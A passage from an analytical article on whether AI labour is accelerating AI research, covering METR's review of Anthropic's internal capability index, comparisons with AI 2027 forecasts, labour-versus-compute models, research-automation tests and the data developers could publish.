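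METR had access to models that the public index leaves out, including three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 but had not released. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The internal models make that argument hard to defend in Anthropic's case, although they provide little evidence about other developers.

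The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty. Overall, METR estimates a speed-up of about 2 and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It limits this estimate to well-specified tasks, which are easier to turn into benchmarks and probably easier to train on.

An acceleration does not by itself show that AI labour caused it. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in several capability measures that seems to coincide with the first reasoning models in 2024, before AI agents did much research. METR likewise thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025. Combining companies that grow at different rates can also create an apparent acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold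 in early 2026. Much of the rise in the growth rate occurred because Anthropic, which had long grown about tenfold a year, became a larger part of the total.

The doubled pace also does not show that progress would keep accelerating on fixed hardware. If Anthropic's index now rises at 1.9 times a rate of 14 points a year, it gains about 9 points in four months. If reported productivity doubled over that period, it rose about 8 per cent per point. This is close to the 9 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues calculated from earlier reports, and below their threshold of 15 per cent.

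### From faster capabilities to a research speed-up

AI 2027 and most of the other models forecast a speed-up in algorithmic progress, not in capabilities overall. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of all progress before October 2025 came from growing training compute and half from better algorithms. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. If both are right, algorithms would have to contribute three times as much as before for the pace of total progress to double.

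AI may not have caused the whole increase. If it caused just over half of the acceleration, algorithms would have improved about twice as fast as before even without it, so the speed-up from AI is 1.5. If AI caused all of the acceleration, the speed-up is 3. Using METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for total progress, the research speed-up could be from 1.2 to 5. These figures exclude any help AI gave before October 2025.

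| | AI 2027, early 2027 | Anthropic, latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 300,000 copies writing | 30,000 agents on one platform |
| Tokens a second | 69 million | about 1.4 million at public speeds |
| Speed-up in algorithmic progress | 4 times | roughly 1.5 to 3 times |

thezvi considers Anthropic several months ahead of AI 2027. The figures are too uncertain to confirm this. From a speed-up of 3 in October 2026, reaching 4 in early 2027 would take only another third, but from 1.5 it would have to rise almost threefold in a few months. The forecasters themselves had moved their dates later by then. Kokotajlo's inputs from August 2026 put automated coding in about May 2028, more than a year later than in the scenario.

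The comparison suggests that the speed-up forecast in AI 2027 needed far fewer copies than the scenario described. If Anthropic's agents write a few per cent of the forecast tokens and already provide a large part of the forecast speed-up, the number of copies matters less than what they do and how well people direct them. METR heard that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people and less from autonomous work.

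Kwa's equations err in the opposite direction and predict too little speed-up. With the middle values of his ranges, the exponent on labour is about 0.21. Automating 26 per cent of tasks would then speed up software progress by only 7 per cent, and automating 90 per cent would speed it up by a factor of 1.6. A measured speed-up of 2 or 3 could mean that AI does nearly everything, that labour matters more than he assumed, or that AI helps people choose better experiments, which his model does not include.

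Many forecasters had expected less. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In an August 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 per cent.

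### AI systems tested on research

The models that extend to full automation assume that AI can do research without people, and tests of this give mixed results. According to developers' own reports, summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, recent AI models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging. Anthropic also compared research decisions made by Claude with those made by its own researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the models released in 2025.

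Researchers outside the companies have found clearer limits. In 2026, Trehan and Chopra described four autonomous research attempts and reported weaknesses in both research taste and execution. In an earlier study by Si and colleagues, which involved more than 100 language-processing researchers, AI's research ideas were rated higher than people's. The two results are compatible because a highly rated idea may still fail as an experiment. In METR's NanoGPT test, the AI agents' progress also levelled off, while people continued to improve.

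These tests use older models than the ones behind Anthropic's acceleration, and most of their tasks are much shorter than a research project. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This is the key ability to track for the AI Futures Model, in which research taste drives progress once AI has automated coding.

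### Why the data fit both a labour limit and a compute limit

A speed-up of 1.5 to 3 is not enough to determine how easily labour replaces experiment compute. The table shows research output for three possible gains in labour productivity, with experiment compute held fixed and equal weights on labour and experiment compute. It leaves out diminishing returns to parallel work.

| True gain in labour productivity | CES, elasticity 0.6 | CES, elasticity 0.87 | Cobb-Douglas |
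|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 times | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 12 times | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

If staff are really four times as productive, all three rules fit the measured range. If they are 12 times as productive, only the first fits, but ruling out the others would take a much more precise measurement. The first rule has a ceiling of 2.8 and the last has none, so their predictions diverge widely later, even though they are nearly the same now.

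Experiment compute didn't stay fixed either. Developers kept adding chips while AI labour grew, and even if growth in training compute did not speed up, growth in compute for experiments or for running AI researchers could have. METR saw no sign that a shortage of training compute, experiment compute or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This is the most direct evidence so far against a tight compute limit. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information, and says it is not confident in its current assessment. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

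Deliberate pauses complicate the data further. In 2026 developers paused some training for safety reasons, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express. None of the models discussed here accounts for developers that have the chips to go faster but choose not to.

A pause in research can look like a hardware shortage. If a company stops all research and training for three months of a year, and its models' capabilities still rise as much as in an ordinary year, the annual trend shows no change even though the company worked a third faster during the other nine months. If it stops only its large training runs and continues with experiments, new methods accumulate and the next model makes an unusually large jump. A modeller who fitted a curve through that jump would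 mistake the end of the pause for an acceleration. Delaying the release of finished models has the same effect on an index that covers only public models.

### The measurements that would fix the models' inputs

Cunningham and colleagues list data that developers could publish, and they match each item to part of their model. The table gives the main items except the experiments, which would randomise labour and compute budgets to measure how easily one replaces the other.

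| Measurement | Model input it would help fix |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Growth of algorithmic efficiency |
| Research staff by seniority and type of work | Growth of human research labour |
| Spending on experiment compute, by area and over time | Growth of experiment compute and its weight in research |
| Spending on inference for research, by area and over time | Growth of AI labour and its weight in research |
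| Total research spending and an index of input prices | A second estimate of growth in research effort |
| Randomised trials of the gain from more capable AI | How much research effort rises with capability |
| Results of AI agents on real training problems at different costs | How much AI contributes on its own |
| Algorithmic efficiency at several training scales | How much capability rises with efficiency |
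| Spending on data, and the effect of capability on financing costs | Strength of the loops through data and income |

The first item, the growth rate of efficiency, may be the most valuable. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it would remove 45 per cent of his model's uncertainty about a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten.

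Spending on inference for research has the least public data of any item. Cunningham and colleagues calculate growth in research effort as the spending-weighted average of logarithmic growth in staff, experiment compute and inference compute. Suppose that in a year staff grow 2.5-fold, experiment compute 3-fold and inference for research 100-fold.

| Share of research spending (staff, experiments, inference) | Growth of research effort | Gain per index point needed for acceleration |
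|---|---|---|
| 35%, 60%, 5% | 3.4 times | 17% |
| 30%, 50%, 20% | 5.7 times | 24% |

The last column is calculated by assuming that algorithmic efficiency still only triples in that year, so faster growth in research effort means a lower return to research.

The same spending share gives a second estimate of what AI adds. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2023 study of how inference compute can replace training compute to estimate that one index point is equivalent to 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour, measured in logarithms. If developers choose the cheapest mix of inputs, total research effort rises by that figure multiplied by inference's share of spending. With a share of 10 per cent, the gain is 1.5 to 3 per cent per point. Reaching the 15 per cent threshold would require spending at least half the research budget on running AI researchers. This estimate is far more pessimistic than the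 one from staff reports, although the 2023 study predates today's agents.

METR has seen many of the figures on the list, including Anthropic's staff numbers, training compute, algorithmic efficiency and spending on agents over time. But Anthropic could redact anything in the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

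Developers could publish some of the data the models need without revealing such details. For instance, a company could have an outside auditor confirm its return to research each year while keeping secret the two growth rates used to calculate it.
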